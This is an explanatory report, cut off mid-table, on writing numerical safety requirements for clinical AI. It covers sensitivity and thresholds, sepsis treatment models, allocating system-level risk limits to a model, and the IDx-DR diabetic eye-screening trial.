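# Safety requirements for clinical AI: setting numerical limits and assuring the whole system

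## What a safety requirement for clinical AI is

Clinical AI is software that uses a statistical model of past patient data to help with medical care. Some products read X-rays or photographs of skin, and others estimate a patient's risk of infection, suggest a treatment or draft consultation notes. A diagnostic system usually sorts patients into those who may have a condition and those who probably do not, and it sorts some of them wrongly. A safety requirement is a testable condition that a clinical AI system, or one of its parts, must meet to keep a dangerous situation under acceptable control. It is often a numerical limit, such as the largest share of cancers the software may miss.

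Safety requirements for clinical AI draw on medical statistics to count errors and on safety engineering to explain how an error leads to an accident. Much of safety engineering comes from work on aircraft, reactors and chemical plants.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for pneumonia on the chest X-rays of 10,000 patients, 5% of whom have it. The software flags 95% of the people with pneumonia and clears 80% of the people without. (These figures are invented, and round so that the arithmetic stays easy.)

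| | Software flags | Software clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has pneumonia | 475 | 25 (missed cases) | 500 |
| Does not have it | 1,900 (false alarms) | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,375 | 7,625 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition that the test flags, here 475 of 500, or 95%. The false-negative rate is the share of those people that the test misses, here 25 of 500, or 5%. It always equals 1 minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of people without the condition that the test clears, here 7,600 of 9,500, or 80%.

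The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, here 7,600 of 7,625, or 99.7%. It is calculated from a column, whereas the previous three figures come from the rows. Positive results are much less reliable in this example, since only 475 of the 2,375 flagged patients, one in five, have pneumonia.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that a test's sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable, while its predictive values change with how common the disease is. If 20% of the patients had pneumonia, the same software would miss 100 of the 2,000 people who had it. Its false-negative rate would still be 5%, but its NPV would fall to 98.5%. Whether the software meets a limit on NPV therefore depends partly on the patients, which is one reason a high NPV can mislead.

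These figures can still change after the model is finished. The software gives each X-ray a score and treats the case as positive if the score is above the operating threshold. Lowering the threshold might raise sensitivity to 98% and reduce specificity to 65%, so that the software misses 10 people instead of 25 and false alarms rise from 1,900 to 3,325. Raising it might give a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%, with 75 missed cases and 760 false alarms. How much specificity falls as sensitivity rises depends on the model, but every model has this trade-off. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* notes that moving the threshold does not change the number of diseased people.

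The best of the three thresholds depends on how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a false alarm. Lowering the original threshold finds 15 more cases but adds 1,425 false alarms, or 95 for each extra case. Someone who thinks a missed pneumonia is ten times as bad as a false alarm should choose the highest threshold. At fifty times as bad, the original is best, and at a hundred times, the lowest is. Choosing a threshold therefore always involves a judgement about harm, even if nobody wrote it down. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a legal and technical analysis of performance testing, that even weighting the errors this way assumes that one can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system, which is ethically controversial.

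The right weight also depends on what happens to the patient next. McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility and Regulation*, interviewed a data scientist at a medical-device company. The data scientist thought that when a disease progresses slowly and the patient comes back every year, missed cases are less serious than outsiders might expect, and needless referrals are a greater burden on the system. Pneumonia in an emergency department is nearly the opposite case.

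### From a score to a requirement

A safety requirement states what a model must achieve, for whom, in what setting, and with what confidence this must be shown. "The AI shall be accurate" specifies none of these. A performance figure is not a requirement, because it only records what a model scored on a test.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" once its duties for those systems apply, but it gives no number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that legislators meant accuracy broadly, as the ability to do the intended task, and left the detail to technical standards. The researchers expect those standards to prescribe procedures but leave companies the hard choices of which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and where to set the pass mark.

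Accuracy in the statistical sense, the share of all results that are correct, is a poor safety measure for rare conditions. The software in the table has an accuracy of 80.75%. A program that cleared every patient would score 95% but miss all 500 people with pneumonia.

Asking for software that is "as accurate as possible" does not help either. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (2023) describes that wording as suitable for research competitions but too imprecise for a responsible product, and suggests instead requiring a first release to have recall (another name for sensitivity) above 90%. This is better, but it does not specify which patients the figure covers or how many of them a tester must examine to support it.

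A complete requirement for the pneumonia software might read:

> This requirement covers adults whom the emergency department sends for a chest X-ray on machine types A and B. At its fixed operating threshold, the software shall flag at least 92% of those with pneumonia and clear at least 78% of those without. Two radiologists shall decide independently who has pneumonia, and a third shall settle disagreements. The manufacturer shall show that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval meets each limit, using at least 500 confirmed cases from hospitals that supplied no training data. It shall also report results separately by sex, age group and machine type. A radiologist shall read every flagged X-ray within one hour and every cleared one within 24 hours.

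This is long, but leaving out any part causes a known problem. The patients need to be specified, for example, because a model's results may not apply to everyone. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, cites a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, so its headline results are weak evidence of how well it would work for women.

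The sentence about radiologists matters because someone has to decide what the right answer was. Hawkins and colleagues describe a study in which the same eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors, in relative terms, when it was scored against labels that specialists had agreed on through discussion instead of labels set by majority vote.

There are two limits because software could meet a limit on sensitivity alone by flagging everybody.

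Another part of the requirement is confidence. A confidence interval is, loosely, the range of true values compatible with a test result. If the software finds 95 of 100 cases of pneumonia, its measured sensitivity is 95%, but the interval runs from roughly 89% to 98%, and the software fails the requirement. If it finds 475 of 500, the measured sensitivity is the same, but the interval runs from roughly 93% to 97%, and the software passes. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) builds its method on this point. It sets a lower specification limit (the minimum acceptable performance) and accounts for uncertainty when testing against it. Greater confidence requires testing more patients, and at 5% prevalence a tester needs about 10,000 to find 500 cases.

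The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends much the same approach. Its non-binding guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still in draft, recommends that manufacturers report performance criteria they fixed in advance, confidence intervals on every estimate and results for important subgroups. If a product lets a hospital choose its own operating threshold, the FDA wants the labelling to explain when a different setting is appropriate and how staff can tell which setting is in use. Otherwise a hospital could run the software at a threshold other than the one at which it was tested.

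### The system around the model

The last sentence of the pneumonia requirement concerns radiologists, so improving the model cannot satisfy it. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* uses an everyday example, an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care, to show why such clauses belong in a specification.

A hazard is a state of the care process that could lead to patient harm. For the pump, one hazard would be delivering a drug at the wrong rate while the nurse believes the rate is right. At that point, nobody has been harmed yet. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hazards from accidents because engineers can still design out a hazard or add controls that return the system to a normal state.

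Many of the requirements for the pump in the University of York guidance apply to people. Nurses and doctors need to keep up their clinical skills so that they can take over when the pump fails, and they need training so that they don't rely on it too much. Other requirements concern the design around the model, such as a manual override and alerts that keep staff aware of the pump's behaviour without overloading them. The pump's software and the people, procedures, equipment and organisation through which it affects care together form a sociotechnical system.

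A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the pump, the claim might be that a wrong rate cannot go unnoticed for long enough to injure a patient. Tests of the dosing model would support part of that claim. The rest would need other evidence, such as simulations of nurses responding to alerts during a busy shift. A safety case for the model alone does not cover that part, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to the machine-learning component and uses an acceptable level of risk set elsewhere. The method does account for human oversight when setting the model's targets. In cancer screening, for example, the error rates a model may have depend partly on how closely a clinician checks its output.

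Kroll and colleagues make the stronger claim that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The pneumonia software, for example, flags 2,375 patients. Suppose the radiologists can read only 1,500 of those X-rays promptly, in no particular order. Then 875 flagged patients wait, even though the software has met its requirement. About 175 of them have pneumonia, seven times as many as the software missed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a technically correct recommendation does harm because the threshold behind it sends more patients onward than the service can handle.

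Errors also don't always cause harm, so counting bad outputs can give a poor estimate of injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, and that 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final records. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system.

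It is harder to say how far this should shift effort away from the model. Kroll and colleagues reason largely from disasters such as the Challenger explosion, and studying disasters alone cannot show how often organisations with the same faults avoided one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin concede that the rate of harm from clinical AI is unknown, because incident reports do not record how many patients were exposed, and that there is little evidence that governance processes reduce it. The system view is well supported as an account of how patients come to harm, but less well as a guide to which safeguards work.

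### Who sets requirements and who checks them

The manufacturer usually proposes the numerical limits, because it must identify its device's hazards and show how it controls them, commonly under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical-device risk. The FDA assesses devices itself before sale. In Britain and the EU, according to McGarry and colleagues, separate approved bodies do this, and regulators such as Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) concentrate on devices already in use. England's health service adds two standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep clinical safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, while DCB0160 covers the risks that arise when a hospital uses the product. According to NHS guidance, the hospital has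 a right to see the manufacturer's safety case report. It has good reason to ask for the report, which includes any risk controls that the manufacturer has handed over to the hospital. NHS England is reviewing both standards and accepts that they do not adequately address AI.

None of these bodies necessarily explains why a limit is 92% and not 90%. Hawkins and colleagues name the usual sources for such criteria: the performance of the system already in use, an existing standard, or the judgement of experts and others with a stake in the outcome. *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, a statement by a consortium of specialists on software that examines pictures from a swallowed camera, sets its minimum by comparison with expert readers. The software's false-positive rate must not be significantly above theirs. Sometimes a figure has no stated source or derivation.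 *KinyaMed* (2026) acknowledges this for two of its own: the requirement that its medical system find at least 91% of critical cases, and the weighting of a missed critical case at ten times any other error.

The 92% in the pneumonia requirement has the same defect. Real systems in sepsis care, eye screening, cancer diagnosis and other areas are better examples for examining where the number in a requirement comes from and what conditions outside the model must hold for patients to be safe.

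## Sepsis treatment advice: deriving a requirement from a hazard

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. By one estimate, it causes one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but the best doses remain uncertain. Researchers have tried to learn better doses from hospital records through reinforcement learning, a technique in which software searches for the sequence of actions that yields the most reward.

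In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) took a published model of this kind and worked out what it would have to do to be safe in a hospital. The model picks one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses. In training, it gained 15 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if not. It also earned rewards along the way for better organ function and lower lactate (a chemical in the blood that rises when circulation is poor). The reward does not depend on how abruptly a dose changes.

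### From the workflow to the hazard

Jia and colleagues began by mapping the workflow around the model. A doctor writes down a dose, sees the software's recommendation and makes the final decision, and then a nurse gives the drug. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. The team reversed the order so that a later trial could measure how far the software shifts doctors from their own judgement, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

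Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant then searched this workflow for hazards. They used SHARD, a method derived from safety studies of chemical plants. For each flow of information, the team asked what would happen if it were missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: the patient might get no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose or a late dose, or the dose might change suddenly from one step to the next. The team left out "early" because clinicians are still researching whether earlier vasopressors help.

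Jia and colleagues developed only the last of the six in detail. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a change in dose affects the patient almost at once. A sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

The team worked backwards from the bedside and found 19 possible causes of a sudden change. These include a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's arithmetic error, and a sharp change that the software recommends and the doctor accepts. Five of the 19 lie in the model's design and training, and another five in the data it receives, such as test results from the wrong patient.

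To turn this into a requirement on the model, the team looked at the point where the recommendation reaches the doctor, where the failure would be a recommendation to change the dose sharply. Their requirement, labelled R0, is that "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice." They added five lower-level requirements to support it. For example, the model must have enough information about the patient, and its training must include "an appropriate reward function" and a penalty for hazardous behaviour.

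### What the test found

Jia and colleagues built the model to follow the five lower-level requirements and tested whether it met R0. They used MIMIC-III, a large public database of hospital records, and set aside 2,160 patients for the test. For each patient, they found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive steps and counted it as hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. That is a large change, since doctors regard a dose above 0.5 as high and rarely go above 1.0.

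| Source of the doses | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of 2,160 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as recorded | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The original model failed badly, even though it satisfied all five requirements meant to secure R0. One of them, "An appropriate reward function shall be defined", gives a tester nothing to measure, so almost any model can satisfy it.

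The team then gave the model an extra input, the change in dose from the previous step, and added a penalty during training. The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the size of the change beyond that. Sudden changes fell by 77.5%, and Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified model met R0.

It is hard to say whether they were right, because R0 does not define "close". The modified model's rate is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and with 2,160 patients chance cannot explain the gap. The model would have met a limit of 10% but not a limit of twice the clinicians' rate, and the team set neither before the test.

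The measure itself can miss large dose changes. The model's five vasopressor levels have typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between zero and the top level exceeds 0.75. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, which doesn't count, although the difference would hardly matter to the patient. The training penalty uses the same cut-off, so some of the improvement could come from jumps that shrank to just below it.

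R0 also compares only the rates of sudden dose changes, not which patients have them. Some of the clinicians' 60 sudden changes were presumably responses to an emergency. Software that changed the dose sharply in the wrong 3% of patients would still match the clinicians' rate exactly.

The top-level claim of the safety case built on these results is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is under control. Jia and colleagues fill in the argument for sudden vasopressor changes and mark the branches for fluids and the other hazards as undeveloped. Part of the argument is that doctors will make an informed final decision. The evidence for this is a ranking of the patient measurements that most influence the model. The ranking looks clinically sensible, but it does not show that a doctor would notice a bad dose.

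### The AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, made a similar analysis of another reinforcement-learning system for sepsis, the AI Clinician. They put numbers on the unsafe decisions themselves. From expert opinion and the medical literature they defined four situations in which a particular dose would probably be too low or too high, and they counted how often clinicians had chosen it. (Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, and central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.)

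| Patient's condition | Decision counted as unsafe | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

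The researchers retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made. But the retrained treatment policy had a lower estimated value, 90 against 99.5 for the original, on a scale where the clinicians scored 0. These values depend on the reward function and aren't survival rates.

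These counts come from the training data, so the improvement might be smaller in new patients. The baseline is also doubtful. By the study's definition, clinicians acted unsafely in more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure. But Festor and colleagues found that the patients in these "unsafe" cases tended to be less ill, and they suggest that doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. If many of these decisions were reasonable, making fewer of them than clinicians do is weak evidence of safety.

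Records cannot settle this, and the AI Clinician's developers have moved on to prospective studies. The protocol for the first, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, covers four intensive-care units in two NHS trusts. Off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data with the software's recommendations, so the software could not affect care. The second study would run the software in real time at the bedside, again in four units, according to Veeva's copy of the trial registration, *AI Clinician XP2*. According to MedPath's copy, *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, the investigators ask doctors whether they will change their prescription after seeing the recommendation, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the recommended dose automatically. The answers would help estimate how often a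 doctor would stop a bad dose, which neither retrospective study could do.

### The general method

Festor and colleagues followed AMLAS, the York safety-case method, which has six stages:

1. Safety assurance scoping: decide which of the system's safety requirements the machine-learning component must help to meet.
2. Safety requirements: translate them into measurable requirements on the model.
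3. Data management: specify, collect and check the data.
4. Model learning: train the model and test it during development.
5. Model verification: test it against the requirements with separate data.
6. Model deployment: integrate it into the wider system and test the result.

Developers write part of the safety case at every stage. They can return to an earlier stage when a problem emerges later, as the York team did after its first model failed.

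The first two stages carry out the allocation. A stage 1 requirement contains no performance metric and does not depend on the technology. For the sepsis model, it might be that the advice must not expose patients to dangerous swings in dose. At stage 2, this becomes a limit on the share of patients whose dose changes by more than a stated amount. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a gap between such a requirement and what people intend, and the uncounted jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is an example.

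Every model needs requirements for performance and robustness, meaning how well it copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. A backup, such as a human check, can justify looser requirements on the model, but developers who rely on human checks have to allow for automation bias. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. Hawkins and colleagues expect it to help with reinforcement learning too, mainly in its stages on requirements and data.

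The NHS supplement *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, recommends involving clinicians in stages 1, 2, 3 and 6, where they can describe how care works in practice, judge whether the data make clinical sense and try the finished system. Developers should justify each metric on grounds of patient safety and will usually need several, since a high overall score can hide poor results on rare conditions.

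Some properties, such as whether clinicians can interpret or trust an output, are hard to express as numbers. The supplement calls these "soft constraints" and advises engineers and clinicians to agree early on what they mean and how to judge them, because people use the words differently. It also recommends a requirement for data drift, a change in the patients or their data after training. The model should either still be able to make a prediction on unfamiliar data or raise a warning. The manufacturer and the hospital share responsibility for monitoring, and a manufacturer that claims it can monitor safety alone should have to produce evidence.

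AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as given. ISO 14971 treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, safety teams commonly use five grades of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and five of likelihood, from very low to very high. They use a grid to convert each pair of grades into a risk rating.

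Jia and colleagues used DCB0160's categories to grade a sudden change in dose as "major/considerable". Their published analysis gives no likelihood. Even if it did, a likelihood grade such as "low" would help the team decide which hazards to control first, but a developer could not use it to determine whether the model may change the dose sharply in 3% of patients or in 8%. For that, the team needs a numerical limit for the whole system and a way to derive the model's limit from it.

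### Working down from a system limit

Suppose a hospital decides that a diagnostic service may miss at most 1 patient in every 1,000 it examines. (The figures are invented.) Of those patients, 5% have the disease, and clinicians who review the results catch 60% of the cases that the model misses. A patient goes home undiagnosed only if the patient has the disease, the model misses it and the reviewer misses it too, so:

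> missed patients as a share of everyone examined = share with the disease × model's false-negative rate × share of the model's misses that reviewers also miss

With these figures, 0.001 = 0.05 × false-negative rate × 0.4, so the model's false-negative rate can be at most 5%. Of 100,000 patients, 5,000 have the disease and the model misses 250 of them. The reviewers find 150 of those, which leaves 100 undetected.

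If the reviewers catch only 20%, 200 patients go home undiagnosed, twice as many as the hospital allows, although the model has not changed. To meet the limit, the model's false-negative rate would have to fall to 2.5%, or to 2% with no reviewers.

A limit on missed cases per patient examined becomes looser as the disease becomes rarer. If only 1% of patients had the disease, the same limit would let the model miss a quarter of all cases. A hospital that uses this kind of limit should therefore also limit the share of people with the disease who go undiagnosed.

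The same reasoning applies to the sepsis model. Its modified version recommended a sudden change for 170 of the 2,160 patients, compared with 60 in the clinicians' records. If doctors followed all its other advice, they would have to stop about 65% of those changes to leave patients no worse off on this measure. For the original model, they would have to stop 92%. Jia and colleagues do not estimate what share of the changes doctors would actually stop, so their safety case does not show how much a doctor's final decision reduces the risk.

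Aircraft engineers already divide system-level limits in this way for hardware. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) extends the method to a model that uses a camera to detect no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots if they are approaching one. Aviation guidance links each grade of severity to a tolerable probability. A failure of this alert counts as minor because the pilots are also watching for signs, so the tolerable probability is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The sign detector's share of this, derived from an analysis of how the system's parts can fail, is 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

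The detector gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the model finds it in at least six. It therefore fails when the model misses the sign in seven or more. Pai treats the images as independent trials and calculates that the detector meets its objective if the model misses the sign in at most 12.4% of images. Pai sets the limit at 10% to leave some margin. Even with a model that misses the sign this often, the detector would fail only about once in 20,000 operations, provided that the model's errors rarely coincide.

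### When errors coincide

In reality, misses would often occur together because the 12 images show the same sign from the same aircraft within a few seconds. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the model finds a sign in all 12 images or in none, the detector misses 10% of signs, 500 times its objective.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but says that engineers should assume independence only to write the requirements, and must then verify the system with realistic sequences of images. This is a fair defence as long as they test the whole detector as well as the model. Doing so takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the detector fails in fewer than 2 of 10,000 operations, they would need about 15,000 independent runs without a failure.

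The medical example has the same weakness, in the 60%. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 people with the disease have obvious signs of it and 1,000 have subtle ones. The model misses 1% of the obvious cases and 21% of the subtle ones, or 250 in all, as before. Reviewers working alone would find 70% of the obvious cases and 20% of the subtle ones, which is 60% overall. But most of the cases that the model misses are subtle:

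| | Model misses | Reviewers then find | Patients still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Subtle cases | 210 | 42 | 168 |
| Total | 250 | 70 | 180 |

The reviewers catch 28% of the model's misses, and the service misses 1.8 patients per 1,000. Nobody has performed worse than expected, but the hospital measured its reviewers on all cases and then applied the result to the hardest ones. Reviewers might catch an even smaller share in practice, because people may check less carefully when the software is usually right. A hospital that relies on this kind of allocation should measure how many of the model's misses reviewers catch while they can see its output.

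Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests that developers could limit the number of consecutive errors as well as the average error rate. For the aircraft, a limit on consecutive errors would rule out a model that misses the same sign 12 times.

Even with independent errors, the model's test result needs a margin. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) calculates one for a car that must miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. If the car operates outside the tested conditions 0.05% of the time, and engineers assume it always fails there, the limit for the test falls to 0.15%. If a further 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels that hide a miss, the limit falls to 0.05%. A check during driving that catches 30% of the misses raises it to 0.11%.

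Similar deductions would apply in a hospital. Suppose that 0.5% of the people with the disease have scans from a type of machine that nobody tested, and that mistakes in the reference diagnoses hide misses in another 1%. The 5% limit in the example would then become a limit of about 3.5% on the model's test result. Both deductions are estimates. Burton notes that nobody can fully describe the mix of inputs that a complex system will receive, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use.

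### The first number and the missing hazards

All of these calculations need a figure for the tolerable risk of the whole system. Kläs and colleagues name two principles that can provide one. Minimum endogenous mortality compares the risk from a technology with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. This comparison makes little sense for sepsis, which, according to Veeva, killed about 48,000 of the 250,000 people who had it in Britain each year before the pandemic. The other principle, positive risk balance, requires the technology to leave people safer overall than they would be without it.

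Both sepsis studies used a version of the second principle when they compared the software with clinicians. This is a sensible starting point, but it is in tension with the reason for building the software. Researchers turned to reinforcement learning because they believed clinicians' dosing could be improved, yet R0 requires the model to stay close to that dosing. This is defensible for sudden changes, which doctors avoid for good reasons. But requiring the software to imitate clinicians on the total amount of fluid or vasopressor would remove most of the possible benefit. The comparison also doesn't specify how much worse than clinicians the software may be on one measure if it is better on another.

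The other difficulty is that a hazard nobody has listed gets no limit. Under AMLAS, the safety case for the model assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, and a separate safety case has to justify them. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* suggests that teams may need more than one technique to find the full range of hazards, and warns that engineers are unlikely to find them all without clinicians.

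Even known hazards can use up part of the limit. The worked example allocated all 100 permitted misses per 100,000 patients to the model and its reviewers. If lost results and mistaken identities cause 20 of those misses, that leaves 80, and the model's false-negative rate has to be at most 4%.

The two sepsis studies show how easily an analysis can miss a serious hazard. Festor and colleagues' four scenarios each concern the dose at a single moment, and none limits how quickly the dose may change. While a patient's blood pressure stayed between 55 and 95, software could switch the vasopressor between zero and the maximum at every step without making a decision the study counts as unsafe.

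## Diabetic eye screening: a fixed pass mark for sensitivity

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Treatment works best early, before most patients notice anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular photographs of the retina and someone to read them.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph both eyes, and the software reports whether it detects more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the rest should return later for another test. With no second reader to catch them, the software's errors directly affect the patient's care. IDx-DR's developers set their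 pass marks before the trial, whereas the sepsis researchers never defined how "close" to clinicians their model had to be.

### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the test, which the manufacturer funded. In 2017, ten primary-care practices in the United States enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. An outside company held the software, with its operating threshold locked, so the manufacturer could not alter it during the study.

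A certified photographer then took a second set of pictures with another camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina. The photographer also took a scan that measures the retina's thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote. They used the ETDRS scale, a long-established measure of severity, and counted level 35 or above as disease. Swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina, also counted.

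The trial produced both a software result and a reference diagnosis for 819 people:

| | Software detects disease | Software does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

In the main analysis, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7%. The specificity figure is corrected for the extra people with poorly controlled diabetes whom the practices recruited to find enough cases. The software detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

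An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the stricter reference standard, the novice photographers and a less selected group of patients.

### Which figure the software had to beat

The trial's published pass marks are 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The sensitivity estimate is above its mark, but the lower end of its confidence interval is not, so IDx-DR would have failed the pneumonia requirement at the start of this report.

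The trial passed its formal test by ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with 97.5% confidence. The higher figures, 85% and 82.5%, were the alternative hypotheses, which is the performance the planners assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed. The estimated sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval extended below that figure. The trial is therefore good evidence that IDx-DR finds more than three-quarters of cases, but it does not establish that the software finds more than 85%.

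The software missed 25 of the 198 diseased patients. It could have missed 37, for a sensitivity of 81%, and still passed the formal test. For the lower end of the interval to be above 85%, it could have missed no more than 19.

The standard formula for the size of such a trial shows why the planners might have preferred the easier test:

> diseased patients needed = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.04 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

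Here p₀ is the sensitivity to rule out and p₁ is the sensitivity that the planners expect. The 1.96 corresponds to 97.5% confidence, and the 1.04 gives the trial an 85% chance of success if the true sensitivity is p₁. With p₀ at 75% and p₁ at 85%, the formula gives 149 people with the disease, the number the trial planned for. To rule out 85% with software whose true sensitivity is 87.2%, the trial would have needed about 2,300, because the gap between p₀ and p₁ shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.2.

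### Where the 85% came from

Abràmoff and colleagues say only that their figures reflect "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements." The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, gives the same reason in nearly the same words. The number of patients a company can recruit is a reason to choose a particular trial design, but it doesn't affect how many cases a service can safely miss. Neither document explains why the regulator wanted 85% rather than 80% or 90%.

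The 85% pass mark for sensitivity looks demanding compared with earlier studies, in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases on the same severity scale. But it is close to the figures for photographic screening in Britain. *Action on diabetic macular oedema* gives a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 86.1% for such screening, and the English screening programme regards a human grader as adequate with a sensitivity above 85% and sets the mark for specificity at 80%. These comparisons show that 85% is achievable, but nobody appears to have derived it from the amount of sight that patients would lose.

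The FDA argued that the remaining misses were tolerable because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could still find it, and because patients should see an eye specialist regularly anyway. But Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, which was the reason for putting the software in family practices.

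Repeat tests of the same patient are also not fully independent. The FDA's summary describes a separate study in which staff photographed 24 people ten times each. For 23 of them, the software gave the same result every time. If the software misses a patient's disease this year, it will probably miss it again next year unless the disease has progressed. The FDA's argument therefore relies on the software detecting the disease once it is worse. The study results give this some support, since the software detected the disease in every participant at ETDRS level 43 or above.

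The FDA did not make 85%, or any other score, a minimum for later products. Its conditions for this type of device require companies to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, test the software under realistic conditions and train the people who take the photographs. Developers have still reused the figures. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software*, a 2026 evaluation, measures a newer product against 85% and 82.5%.

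### How many patients it takes to prove a limit

Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a system's false-negative rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the system would find each case with probability 0.95 and all *n* cases with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. A tester who sees no misses among 59 people with the disease can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit. At the 97.5% confidence that the IDx-DR trial used, the tester would need to see no misses among 72 people with the disease.

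The tester has to find those 59 people first. At 5% prevalence, that means screening 1,180 people on average, or about 1,450 to be fairly sure of finding enough. Each miss makes the test larger:

| Misses | Diseased patients needed | People to screen at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 |
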